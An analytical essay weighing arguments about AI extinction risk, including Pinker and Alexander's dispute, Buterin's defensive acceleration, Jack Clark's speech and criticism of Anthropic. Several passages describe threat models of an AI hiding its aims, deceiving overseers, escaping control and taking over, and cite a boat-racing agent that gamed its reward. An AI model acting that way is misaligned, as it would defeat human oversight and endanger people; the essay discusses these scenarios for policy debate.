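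The premise about testing has also held up badly. AI companies test their models, but Anthropic's tests missed the behaviour that led to the summer's break-ins. In 2018 Pinker quoted Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down", because that's what building bridges means. But Russell takes the risk from AI very seriously, and Yudkowsky and Soares use the same comparison against AI developers.

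Pinker's remaining argument is that a hostile AI would need human help. In 2018 he called such an AI an "impotent brain in a vat" and quoted the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who pointed out that an AI with a design for a better chip would still have to get somebody to manufacture it, which takes imported materials, airlocks, power plants and time. Robbins reports that Pinker now treats AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as a kind of insurance, and that Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves.

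Alexander's answer is plausible, since any company that can run a factory more cheaply with AI has good reason to do so. *AI 2027* describes such a handover, in which the AI has its own factories and solar panels before it attacks. But a slow handover also weakens his case, because it gives people years to notice that something is wrong. In the scenario, they don't notice because the AI is very good at deceiving them.

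### The chain of probabilities

Pinker's November essay collects writers' scenarios in which AI kills all or most people. In Yudkowsky's, an AI sends DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades someone to mix the products in a beaker. This produces tiny machines that spread around the world on the jet stream, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. In a story by the AI researcher Joshua Clymer, 3% of the population survives.

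Pinker then lists six things that would all have to happen. He calculates that for Alexander's higher estimate of roughly 30% to be right, each would need a probability of about 82%, since 0.82 to the sixth power is 0.30. Pinker finds this absurd for such a long chain.

The arithmetic is correct, but the steps only have to average 82%, and Yudkowsky's warning about the multiple-stage fallacy applies. An AI that can invent self-replicating machines would have a much better chance of overcoming an army than a weaker AI would. The right-hand column below gives invented probabilities for someone who thinks the early steps are uncertain but the later ones are likely once the early ones have happened.

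| What would have to happen | Pinker's equal odds | Odds that depend on the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a truly superhuman AI | 82% | 80% |
| It forms the aim of killing everyone | 82% | 60% |
| It hides this aim and escapes control | 82% | 75% |
| It gains the physical means | 82% | 95% |
| It overcomes all resistance | 82% | 95% |
| It carries out the plan without a fatal error | 82% | 95% |
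| All six | 30% | 31% |

Someone more sceptical might give each of the first three steps 50% and each of the others 80%. The result is about 6%, close to the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. So the list helps show where two people disagree, but it can't show that 30% is absurd.

Pinker's list also leaves out some routes to extinction. His second step requires an AI that intends to kill everyone, but in one of the stories he retells, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people die as a side effect of the AI's manufacturing, when its waste heat boils the oceans. An estimate of the total risk has to include every route, even those nobody has described. Pinker is right, though, that a vivid, detailed story feels more likely than it is. Each added detail, such as the jet stream, makes that particular story less probable.

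Pinker also has a more basic complaint about the numbers, which Robbins quotes him as calling "moods with decimal points". In a 2018 essay for The Globe and Mail, Pinker argued that since nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, a probability for a rare catastrophe mainly reflects how confident the forecaster feels. According to Robbins, Alexander defends calculation. Neither of them can do without it, because deciding how much to spend on safety requires some view of the odds. Pinker's objection also applies to low estimates as much as to high ones.

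### The cost of a false alarm

Pinker also thinks warnings can do harm. Fear of a "missile gap" that didn't exist helped drive the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear that Saddam Hussein might build nuclear weapons helped justify the invasion of Iraq. People can worry about only so many things, and they may give up if they think humanity is finished. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the grim future meant "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love".

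The Iraq example is a good warning for anyone who supports bombing data centres because of a forecast. The survey is weaker evidence, because people who care mainly about their own families may simply be gloomier. Some people who are terrified of AI have started research institutes and a residency for video makers, so despair doesn't always make people passive.

Freitas-Groff (2018) gave the main reply long before Alexander's challenge. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, he argued that critics who say AI safety takes resources from real problems are assuming that AI isn't one. He also pointed out that past mistakes about the future can't justify ignoring every new warning.

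Pinker's favourite example of a past false alarm is Y2K. He doesn't accept that the $100 billion spent on repairs prevented a disaster, because many countries and small businesses did nothing and had no problems either. This makes Y2K a better example than it first appears.

### Whether Pinker attacked people or ideas

Alexander wrote on X that Pinker's main contributions to public discussion had been "to say, or to boost other people saying", insults about people who worry about AI: that they are only scared because they're male, that nobody can trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles", and that they're paranoid and should be laughed out of the room. Pinker was puzzled. He said that he had never called Alexander names or publicly disagreed with him, and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He stood by "preposterous" as a description of most doom scenarios.

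The charge about men probably goes back to Pinker's 2015 essay, where he wrote that gloomy visions of AI project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He found it "telling" that many "techno-prophets" don't consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone. Pinker was mostly criticizing an assumption, and Alexander's version of the charge is cruder. But by calling the assumption "telling", Pinker suggests that it reveals something about the people who make it.

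In other passages, Pinker is plainly writing about people. In his Globe and Mail essay, he puts modern forecasters of doom in a tradition that includes psychics, televangelists and "nut cults", and says that commentators who spread fear gain a reputation for seriousness. In 2023, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that the community worried about AI shares "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. He thought these movements had "jumped the shark" when they moved on from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with digital minds.

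Pinker's claim to have attacked only ideas is therefore wrong, though most of what he wrote is about ideas. He had also disagreed with Alexander publicly but politely. In 2022 he asked whether Alexander was right that larger models would stop making certain blunders, and answered, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". Alexander's list is overstated too. Pinker doesn't mention anybody's lifestyle in the 2015 essay, the two adaptations from his book or the 2022 debate, so that part of the charge has to depend on posts he shared from other people. Those are weaker evidence of what he thinks than posts he wrote himself.

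People on the other side have been at least as personal. Émile P. Torres was still defending research on existential risk in 2019. Torres attacked *Enlightenment Now* in Salon and suggested that Pinker might have deliberately hidden errors, according to Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). In a 2019 blog post, Olle Häggström recommended Torres's article to anyone who still thought Pinker was honest, "as I used to". Alexander calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and says he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm.

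Alexander had earlier advised against this attitude. In an essay that Stafforini quotes in *Steven Pinker*, he mocked people who said they had lost all respect for Pinker over AI, and told them to treat Pinker as a "black box" that produces arguments and to keep the good ones. This was a better approach than the challenge to a debate, and Alexander mostly followed it when he answered Pinker's arguments.

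### The forecasts each holds against the other

Alexander accuses Pinker of doubting at every stage that language models would get much better. He dates the first of these doubts to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 the dispute was about GPT-3, which could fail to work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds one. Alexander expected larger models to get this right, and GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker noted that chatbots still couldn't tell that a person who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander answers with a graph of progress since then, and mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

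Pinker clearly underestimated AI progress, as most forecasters did. But Alexander makes him sound more confident than he was. In 2022, Pinker wrote "perhaps" and admitted that deep learning had already refuted his intuitions. His doubt was also specifically about whether scale alone would be enough, and developers have changed how they train models as well as making them larger. Pinker's 2015 essay would have supported Alexander's criticism better. In it, Pinker called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and thought the economic motivation to match the human mind would probably never last.

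These mistakes weaken Pinker's 2015 argument that people had plenty of time to add safeguards because progress was slow. If he was wrong about the speed, he needs another reason to expect the safeguards to arrive in time. The mistakes don't affect his argument that intelligence and ambition are different things.

Pinker's counterexample is *AI 2027*. It described 2027 as the "modal (most likely) year at the time of publication", and Pinker points out that 2027 was about six weeks away. He adds that the medians were "somewhat longer", but a reader could easily think that Alexander expected everyone to die in 2027. In the scenario, AI becomes far more capable than people in 2027, but the passage Pinker quotes puts the killing in mid-2030.

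The most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and no other year more than 12%. Then 2027 is the mode, but the forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that superhuman AI will arrive in another year or never. If 2027 passes without it, a sceptic who gave that year a 1% chance will have done slightly better. The sceptic gave this outcome a 99% chance and the forecaster gave it 85%, so the odds shift towards the sceptic by a factor of about 1.2. Several such years in a row would shift them much more.

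*AI 2027* is partly to blame for the confusion, since its title includes the year. A precise date attracts readers, and most of them will remember it better than the median forecast.

### What they agree on

Robbins tells both men that they agree AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. "I see more evasion than quarrel," her Ayn Rand complains. This helps correct the impression that a frightened man is arguing with a complacent one. Pinker said in 2022 that he was "all for safety" and listed unemployment, unfair sorting of people and deliberate deception among AI's real dangers.

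The agreement about a ban is less solid. Robbins also reports that Alexander sees two possible futures, one in which alignment research succeeds and another with a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours. He opposes a ban only as long as he has some hope for the research. In 2018, Pinker's advice about a malevolent computer that nobody could switch off was "Don't build one." Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, but they think nobody can tell beforehand which computer will be malevolent and impossible to switch off.

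According to Robbins, Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. Liability suits the dangers Pinker worries about, because a company that expects to pay for an accident will try to prevent it. But no court can collect damages after an extinction, and even with smaller disasters, a company has too little reason to be careful if the harm could exceed everything it owns. Limits on computing power don't have that weakness, but they would also slow down harmless and useful systems, a serious drawback if Pinker is right about the risk.

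## Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, would use both liability, like Pinker, and limits on computing power, like Alexander, but only as parts of a larger programme. He calls it defensive acceleration, or d/acc: speeding up technologies that do more to protect people than to endanger them. The "d" also stands for "decentralised", because he doesn't want a small group to control the protection.

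Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) on 27 November, a month after Andreessen's manifesto and ten days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. In it he thanks people from both camps for feedback, including Nate Soares and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, said that both camps had praised the essay and that this was very rare. The physicist Michael Nielsen wrote in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that the essay combines ideas people often think are in tension.

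### What he accepts from each side

Buterin sees danger behind us and several paths ahead, some of them bad. He thinks that opponents of technology see safety behind and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead.

Buterin largely agrees with Andreessen about the past. He shows a chart of life expectancy over the last century, with dips for the world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward. Better food, sanitation and medicine outweighed every one of them. He concludes that delaying technology by even a decade is extremely harmful. He also thinks US regulators are far too slow to approve drugs, because the public notices a few deaths in an experiment but overlooks the many people who die waiting for a treatment.

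Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about how the improvements came about. New technology often fixes the problems of old technology, but Buterin says this happens only when people set out to do it. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of concern about the climate had persuaded engineers and governments to work on them. If he is right, the optimists' own evidence supports steering technology as well as accelerating it.

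Buterin agrees with extinction-risk advocates that AI differs from earlier technologies. He thinks it is a new kind of mind that may overtake ours, so he compares its rise to the moment when humans surpassed other apes. Optimists compare it to the telephone and the aeroplane, whose critics turned out to be wrong. Buterin thinks a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would probably leave survivors somewhere, but a hostile superintelligence might not. His main reason to expect hostility is the instrumental convergence argument, which a LessWrong commenter accused Pinker of ignoring. He calls it speculative, but thinks an argument that has survived more than a decade of scrutiny warrants some worry.

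Buterin has two further fears that don't involve extinction. The first is that humans would become the pets of superintelligent AI, which is how he sees the humans in Iain Banks's Culture novels. In those novels, machines called Minds run a comfortable civilisation, and people most often named them when he asked which story about superintelligent AI they would like to live in. The second is that AI would help dictators. OpenAI was serving more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar tools would let 500 people control a country. Robots probably wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd, which soldiers sometimes do.

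Buterin distrusts plans to put advanced AI under one trusted body because he fears dictators. He ran nine online polls asking whether people would prefer a ten-year delay for everyone or a monopoly with a ten-year lead. The delay won every time, whichever company, government or international body would hold the monopoly. People who follow a cryptocurrency founder probably dislike central control more than most, so the polls are weak evidence about the public.

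### How defensive acceleration works

Buterin distinguishes technologies that make it easier to attack people from those that make it easier to defend them. He wants funders and engineers to put more effort into the defensive ones, preferably in forms that anyone can use and inspect. He expects this to protect freedom as well as lives, because when attacking is easy, people will accept a strong ruler who promises safety. He argues that the Swiss could govern themselves partly because their mountains were hard to invade, whereas people on the open Eurasian steppe had little protection from conquerors.

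Buterin divides defence into four kinds. The physical kind includes armour and missile shields, but he thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. His example is Starlink, the satellite network that kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded.

The biological defences Buterin proposes include air filters, rapid tests and vaccines that local laboratories can make. Suppose each person with a new virus would infect three others. If cleaner indoor air prevents half of those infections, each case still leads to 1.5 more and the outbreak grows. If tests and masks then prevent half of the remaining infections, each case leads to 0.75 more, so the two partly effective measures together end the outbreak without a mandatory lockdown.

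For digital defence, Buterin favours zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. Someone could prove to a website that they are a unique citizen of some country without giving a name or passport number. The site could then keep out fake accounts without collecting personal data that a hacker might steal.

Informational defence is for disputes in which people can't agree on who the attacker is. Buterin's example is Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to posts. If X published the notes with the most votes, the larger faction would always win. Its software instead models each rating roughly like this:

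rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

If only people who share a note's slant approve of it, the last term accounts for their approval. X publishes a note when its helpfulness term is high, which usually requires approval from people who tend to disagree with each other.

Buterin admits that critics could fairly accuse him of "shoehorning" when he calls some of these tools defensive. A sceptic might add that, as a co-founder of Ethereum, he may have an interest in promoting cryptography. That is a good reason to check his digital examples, but it doesn't affect whether air filters work.

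### Bostrom's older version

Buterin acknowledges that his central idea comes from effective altruists, who call it differential technological development. Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002, arguing that even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, they can still influence the order, and should try to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against.

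To see why the order matters, suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 4 years and the defence against it in 14, and each year in between carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the two would arrive in 2 and 7 years, and the risk would fall to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Accelerationists are therefore right that faster progress across all technology can sometimes make people safer. But speeding up only the defence, so that it arrived in year 4, would remove the risk. Speeding up everything also wouldn't help if the danger came all at once, as it might with the first superintelligence, because the defence would still arrive too late.

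Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies as well as speed up protective ones. Buterin's first essay proposed little for slowing them, and he is much more worried than Bostrom about who would do it. In his second essay, he quotes a scenario from a later Bostrom paper in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and audio for machines to check. Bostrom used the scenario to show what preventing some future catastrophes might require. Buterin uses it as an example of defence without decentralisation, and objects that the people at the centre are often the source of the danger.

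### The plan for short timelines

Buterin returned to the subject in *d/acc* (2025), published that January. He wrote that the most compelling objection had come from people in AI safety. They said defensive technology might be enough if strong AI were fifty years away, but AGI could arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that, so someone would also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin conceded that he had offered no real plan for slowing it.

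Even so, Buterin is wary of regulation. A California bill, SB-1047, would have required safety tests for models that cost over $100 million to train. He disagreed with opponents who claimed it threatened open-source AI, but he came to see its cost threshold as fragile because the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained an excellent model for about $6 million. He also thinks armed forces are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and governments tend to exempt their own forces from regulation.

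Buterin's first proposal is liability. He would start with the users of AI, since they decide how it is used, and include the companies that build or host it because many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He would also consider making people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and does terrible harm with it. A laboratory that synthesises DNA would then have a strong reason to secure its machines. This is a clever way to fund defence, though it would be hard on a small business that took sensible precautions and still got hacked.

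If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Every industrial AI chip would contain a component that lets it run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies couldn't stop one country's machines and leave another's running. Laptops and phones would be exempt.

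How much time this would gain depends on the pace of progress. If the computing power available for AI tripled every year, a 90% cut would undo about two years of growth and a 99% cut about four. But any of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which would concentrate power in a programme that aims to spread it out. Governments might also hesitate to use a switch that turned off ordinary businesses along with the dangerous systems, and the delay could be fatal.

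Buterin calls both measures temporary. He expects laptops to do what supercomputers did about five years earlier, so limits on large machines would eventually stop working. He wants the delay to be used for building defences.

### What he has funded and said since

Buterin funded much of his spending on defence with Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency named after a dog breed. He received an enormous quantity of it in 2021 and gave much of it away. Some of the money went to set up Balvi, a fund for research on airborne disease that requires its projects to be open source. Another share went to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter. According to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, Buterin expected the institute to get $10 million to $25 million for its coins, but it got about $500 million.

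He has since distanced himself from the institute because it moved from a broad programme on existential risk to political campaigning about AI. He considers safeguards inside AI models and DNA-synthesis machines too fragile to rely on, and MEXC reports that he fears enforcing them could lead to a ban on open-source AI. He recently committed about $40 million of his own money to open-source defensive tools, according to COINTURK NEWS. If these figures are right, that is less than a twelfth of what he accidentally gave the institute.

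In March 2026 Buterin disagreed with Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt construction of AI data centres. Basu (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, reports that Buterin still preferred the ability to cut computing power by 90% to 99%.

His most recent dispute is with Scott Alexander, whom he has admired since he was a teenager. Some extinction-risk advocates want worried employees to leave AI companies and tell the public why, a policy they call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Alexander publicly opposed it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause. But Alexander wants to keep a fallback called plan C, in which the companies that care most about safety race ahead of the others, pause just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe.

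In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin objects that this amounts to the plan of nationalists who want America to win the race. Alexander once argued that people should prefer weapons that work better for those who are right, such as evidence, to weapons that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin thinks racing is the second kind, because if five companies each believe they are the careful one, they will all race and each will see the others as the threat. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that one of his alternatives is to divide a powerful model's weights (the numbers that training produces) between countries so that no organisation holds them all.

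Buterin is right that plan C depends on the winner being as careful as it thinks it is. But Alexander can reply that if the careful companies stop, the careless ones will win instead. To answer that, Buterin needs defences strong enough to withstand an AI built by careless people.

### Whether the defences would hold

Extinction-risk advocates doubt that human defences could stop a superintelligence. Buterin's historical examples don't do much to answer this doubt, because people cleaned up smog and protected the ozone layer after years of visible damage. A superintelligence might not give people that much time. It could also study their defences and plan around them, unlike a natural virus, which can't respond to air filters by deciding to spread through food.

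Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over, by hacking computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people, and matches each with a kind of defence. But the AI would need only one of these attacks to succeed. If each defence independently had a 90% chance of holding, all three would hold only 73% of the time. The AI might also find a fourth way nobody had thought of.

Buterin concedes much of this himself. He wrote in 2023 that someone will eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and that "no combination of humans using tools with their hands" could match it. Unlike Verdon, he doesn't trust rival AIs to keep one another in check. Ethereum tries to stop any single program from running most of its network, and cutting the leading program's share from over 70% to under 45% took deliberate effort. He thinks AIs that improve themselves would be harder still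 to balance. His long-term answer, which would take far longer than a two-year pause, is for people to merge with AI, first through brain implants and perhaps later by uploading their minds.

His case is stronger for the years before then. The first AI to attempt something catastrophic may be only slightly more capable than its opponents, and good defences could make it fail in a way that everyone notices. The break-ins of summer 2026 support him, since Kapoor and Narayanan think known security methods would have prevented the one at Hugging Face. Defences could make a big difference if AI improves over several years, but would make little if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it could leap far beyond people very quickly.

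### Whether anyone can tell defence from attack

An accelerationist can object that nobody knows in advance which technologies will prove defensive. This objection follows naturally from Andreessen's distrust of planners and Verdon's belief that breakthroughs are unpredictable. Several of the technologies Buterin favours do have obvious uses in attack. In *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a March 2026 debate from a16z crypto, Buterin and Verdon discussed whether anyone can steer progress.

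| Technology | Use in defence | Use in attack |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite internet | Keeps civilians connected in a war | Controls drones far from their operators |
| Rapid vaccine design | Protects people from a new virus | Lets an attacker immunise its own side first |
| Brain implants | Help people keep up with AI | Could let someone read or alter thoughts |
| Indoor air filters | Remove most airborne germs | None that is obvious |

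Buterin replies that unclear cases don't invalidate the principle. People disagree about whether high taxes reduce freedom, yet they still find the idea of freedom useful. He asks in turn why effective accelerationists are so enthusiastic about military technology. He says that helping Ukraine defend itself was a good use of American weapons, but that welcoming such weapons in general means trusting the strongest country to be on the right side in most wars.

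Buterin's position is also easier to defend because most of his programme is about what to fund. A donor who wrongly classes a technology as defensive may waste some money or, at worst, help an attacker a little. But if a regulator wrongly bans a technology, everybody could lose it for decades, as many optimists believe happened with nuclear power. The accelerationists' objection is therefore much stronger against bans than against grants for technologies such as air filters.

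The objection is strongest for AI itself, because a model that finds software flaws can help both engineers trying to fix them and thieves trying to exploit them. Buterin sympathises with companies that publish their models' weights, partly because this gives defenders everywhere access to good tools, but it gives attackers the same access. For software this may still favour defence, since one fix can protect millions of computers within days. Biology looks riskier, at least until people worldwide can get a vaccine within a month of a pandemic starting, as Buterin hopes they one day will.

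## Jack Clark's case for optimism with fear, and the charge of regulatory capture

Buterin borrows from both camps to decide which technologies to fund. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic, thinks people should be both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. He explained why in a speech at a conference in Berkeley and published it in October 2025 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. A day later, the White House's AI adviser accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get the regulation it wanted.

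### What Clark means by optimism and by fear

Clark begins with a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. He says people who look closely at AI have the opposite experience and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He adds that some people are spending tremendous amounts of money to persuade everyone that it's only a tool.

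Clark's optimism is mainly about how capable AI will become. He defines technology pessimists as people who think AGI is impossible, and optimists as people who think somebody can build it, perhaps soon. He says he became an optimist reluctantly, after a decade of watching AI systems gain surprising new abilities as developers used more computing power. By this definition Yudkowsky is an optimist too. Clark is also an optimist in the ordinary sense, since he expects people to succeed in aligning AI, though he says this isn't certain. He says almost nothing about cures or economic growth, which are most of what Andreessen means by optimism.

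Clark is afraid partly because he is optimistic about how capable AI will become. If AI were never going to improve much, its strange behaviour would hardly matter. His example of such behaviour comes from a boat-racing game that OpenAI used for research in 2016, when he and Dario Amodei worked there. Researchers trained an AI to get a high score, expecting it to finish the race. Instead it circled in the middle of the course and kept hitting the same high-score barrel, crashing into walls and setting itself on fire. Clark sees no real difference between that boat and a language model whose training rewards something that only roughly matches being helpful.

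Clark was also afraid because AI had started to write parts of the tools that developers use to build the next AI. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), he said in October 2026 that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028.

The boat is good evidence that training can produce a system with the wrong aim. Clark has less support for calling AI a creature. He says that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious, and that he is scared by behaviour nobody can fully explain or predict. But he then compares a model that seems aware of being a tool to a hammer that comes off the production line and remarks that it is a hammer. Unlike a hammer, a language model was trained on millions of passages in which people describe themselves,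 so it's much less surprising when the model describes itself.

Clark wants optimism to make people take AI seriously, and fear to stop them from assuming it will be easy to control. He advises AI companies to tell far more people about their worries and then listen to the responses. He also says that people anxious about jobs should force the companies to share economic data, and that people anxious about misaligned AI should force them to publish details about misalignment. He expects a crisis at some point and says that a public crisis gives politicians "air cover for more ambitious things", which people already suspicious of Anthropic could read as a plan to take advantage of a crisis.

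Clark doesn't say how much fear is appropriate or what test result would be frightening enough for Anthropic to stop building, so a reader can't tell what the fear is supposed to change besides how much the company publishes.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei wrote a separate essay for each attitude. In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), he imagined AI fitting 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. "The Adolescence of Technology" (2026) covers the risks, including AI systems that escape control, terrorists with biological weapons, and dictators. It opens with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves.

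The first essay is about benefits, so it complements the second better than Clark's optimism complements his fear. Andreessen could accept most of the first essay. But because the essays are separate, it is easy to quote only one, which may be why some call Amodei a doomer and others a salesman.

### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's answer

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied to Clark on X on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. His accusation applies Andreessen's bootlegger argument to a single company.

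Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a statement the following week. Market Briefs quotes his commitment to "speaking honestly about risks and benefits", and Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* says he also stressed the company's agreement with the administration on key areas of AI policy. 404 Media covered the statement under the headline *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

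Agreeing with the White House doesn't show that a company's warnings are honest. Amodei made a better argument when he pointed out that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would cost it money. But most of those startups build products on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic could still gain from a rule that stopped other startups from training rival models.

### The rules Anthropic supported and opposed

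If Sacks is right that Anthropic wanted regulation to shut out competitors, the company should have supported rules that cost small developers more than they cost Anthropic, and resisted exemptions for small developers.

Anthropic's record before October 2025 mostly contradicts the charge of regulatory capture. California's SB-1047 exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 the company supported SB 53, a milder California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. That June, Clark had complained that New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill, might expose smaller companies to large fines.

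Suppose complying with a law like SB 53 costs $10 million a year. A startup below the revenue threshold would avoid most of that cost. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.02%. Anthropic could therefore gain a small advantage over a mid-sized rival, but not over the startups Sacks said he was defending.

Anthropic also opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years. The proposal would have spared Anthropic, like everybody else, some regulation. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how the proposal collapsed in mid-2025, when Senator Marsha Blackburn backed out of a deal with Senator Ted Cruz less than a day after announcing it.

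The claim about a state "frenzy" looks exaggerated too. State legislators proposed around a thousand AI bills in 2025, many on subjects such as deepfakes, about which Anthropic had said little. Anthropic spent $1.01 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of that year, according to Transformer, compared with $920,000 for OpenAI and $5.8 million for Meta. Those figures exclude state lobbying, but they don't suggest that Anthropic had unusual power over legislators.

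### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The other half of Sacks's charge was "fear-mongering", which implies that Anthropic exaggerates the danger. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the company and made nearly the opposite accusation. In seven posts on X, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The posts had 169 million views within a week, as paddo (2026) noted in *I Agree With Jacob*.

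Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He said executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound sensible, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic didn't have a plan yet.

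Coxon had little financial reason to make this up. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. This is strong evidence that Coxon is sincere, but weaker evidence that the executives are, because they still own their shares. Still, his account of what they say in private is hard to reconcile with the idea that they fake their fear in public. None of this shows that the fear is justified, since sincere people who work together can easily convince one another of something false.

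Stephen Messer, who co-founded the AI company Collective[i], still blamed self-interest a month later. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026) argues that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because that makes them important. He says the warnings moved from jobs to extinction in late 2023, once AI had failed to put people out of work. He has some good figures on jobs, such as a US unemployment rate that stayed around 4.5%, but his history is wrong. The one-line statement on extinction came out in May 2023, and Yudkowsky had been giving the same warning for about two decades by then. Messer also says that people who tell frightening stories about AI have something to sell, but that is equally true of people who run AI companies and tell hopeful stories.

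The technology journalist Brian Merchant rejects the extinction argument, but unlike Sacks, who thinks the fear of extinction serves Anthropic, he sees how it could hurt the company. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, says he spent the week after Coxon's resignation answering questions from people who don't usually talk about AI. He tells them that AI will not exterminate humanity. But he thinks that what big technology companies are actually doing is bad enough, and that the fear of extinction may help the movement against them.

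Merchant's political point may be right, but a movement that recruits people with a claim its leaders think is false has the problem Andreessen attributes to the bootleggers. It could also lose those recruits if they stop believing the claim.

### The complaint of hypocrisy

Coxon's posts also strengthened the accusation that Anthropic means what it says and keeps building anyway, which is almost the opposite of Sacks's accusation. Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan under which the company would continue. In a podcast with the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor, *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say* (2026), Merchant asked why companies would keep building something they thought had even a small chance of killing everyone. The computer scientist Cal Newport gave his response a harsher title, *Anthropic Just Threatened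 to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. In November, *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d’Ancona, 2026) contrasted the company's "pious claims" about preventing an apocalypse with its trillion-dollar stock market flotation.

Anthropic's usual defence is that less careful companies would build the same systems if it stopped. Whether this defence works depends on whether Anthropic raises or lowers the total risk. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% with Anthropic developing AI. If it would be 12% without Anthropic, the company saves 160 million lives in expectation. If it would be 8%, because Anthropic's models lead its rivals to move faster, the company causes 160 million deaths in expectation. Nobody has a reliable way to tell which is closer to the truth, and the people at Anthropic have an obvious reason to prefer the first.

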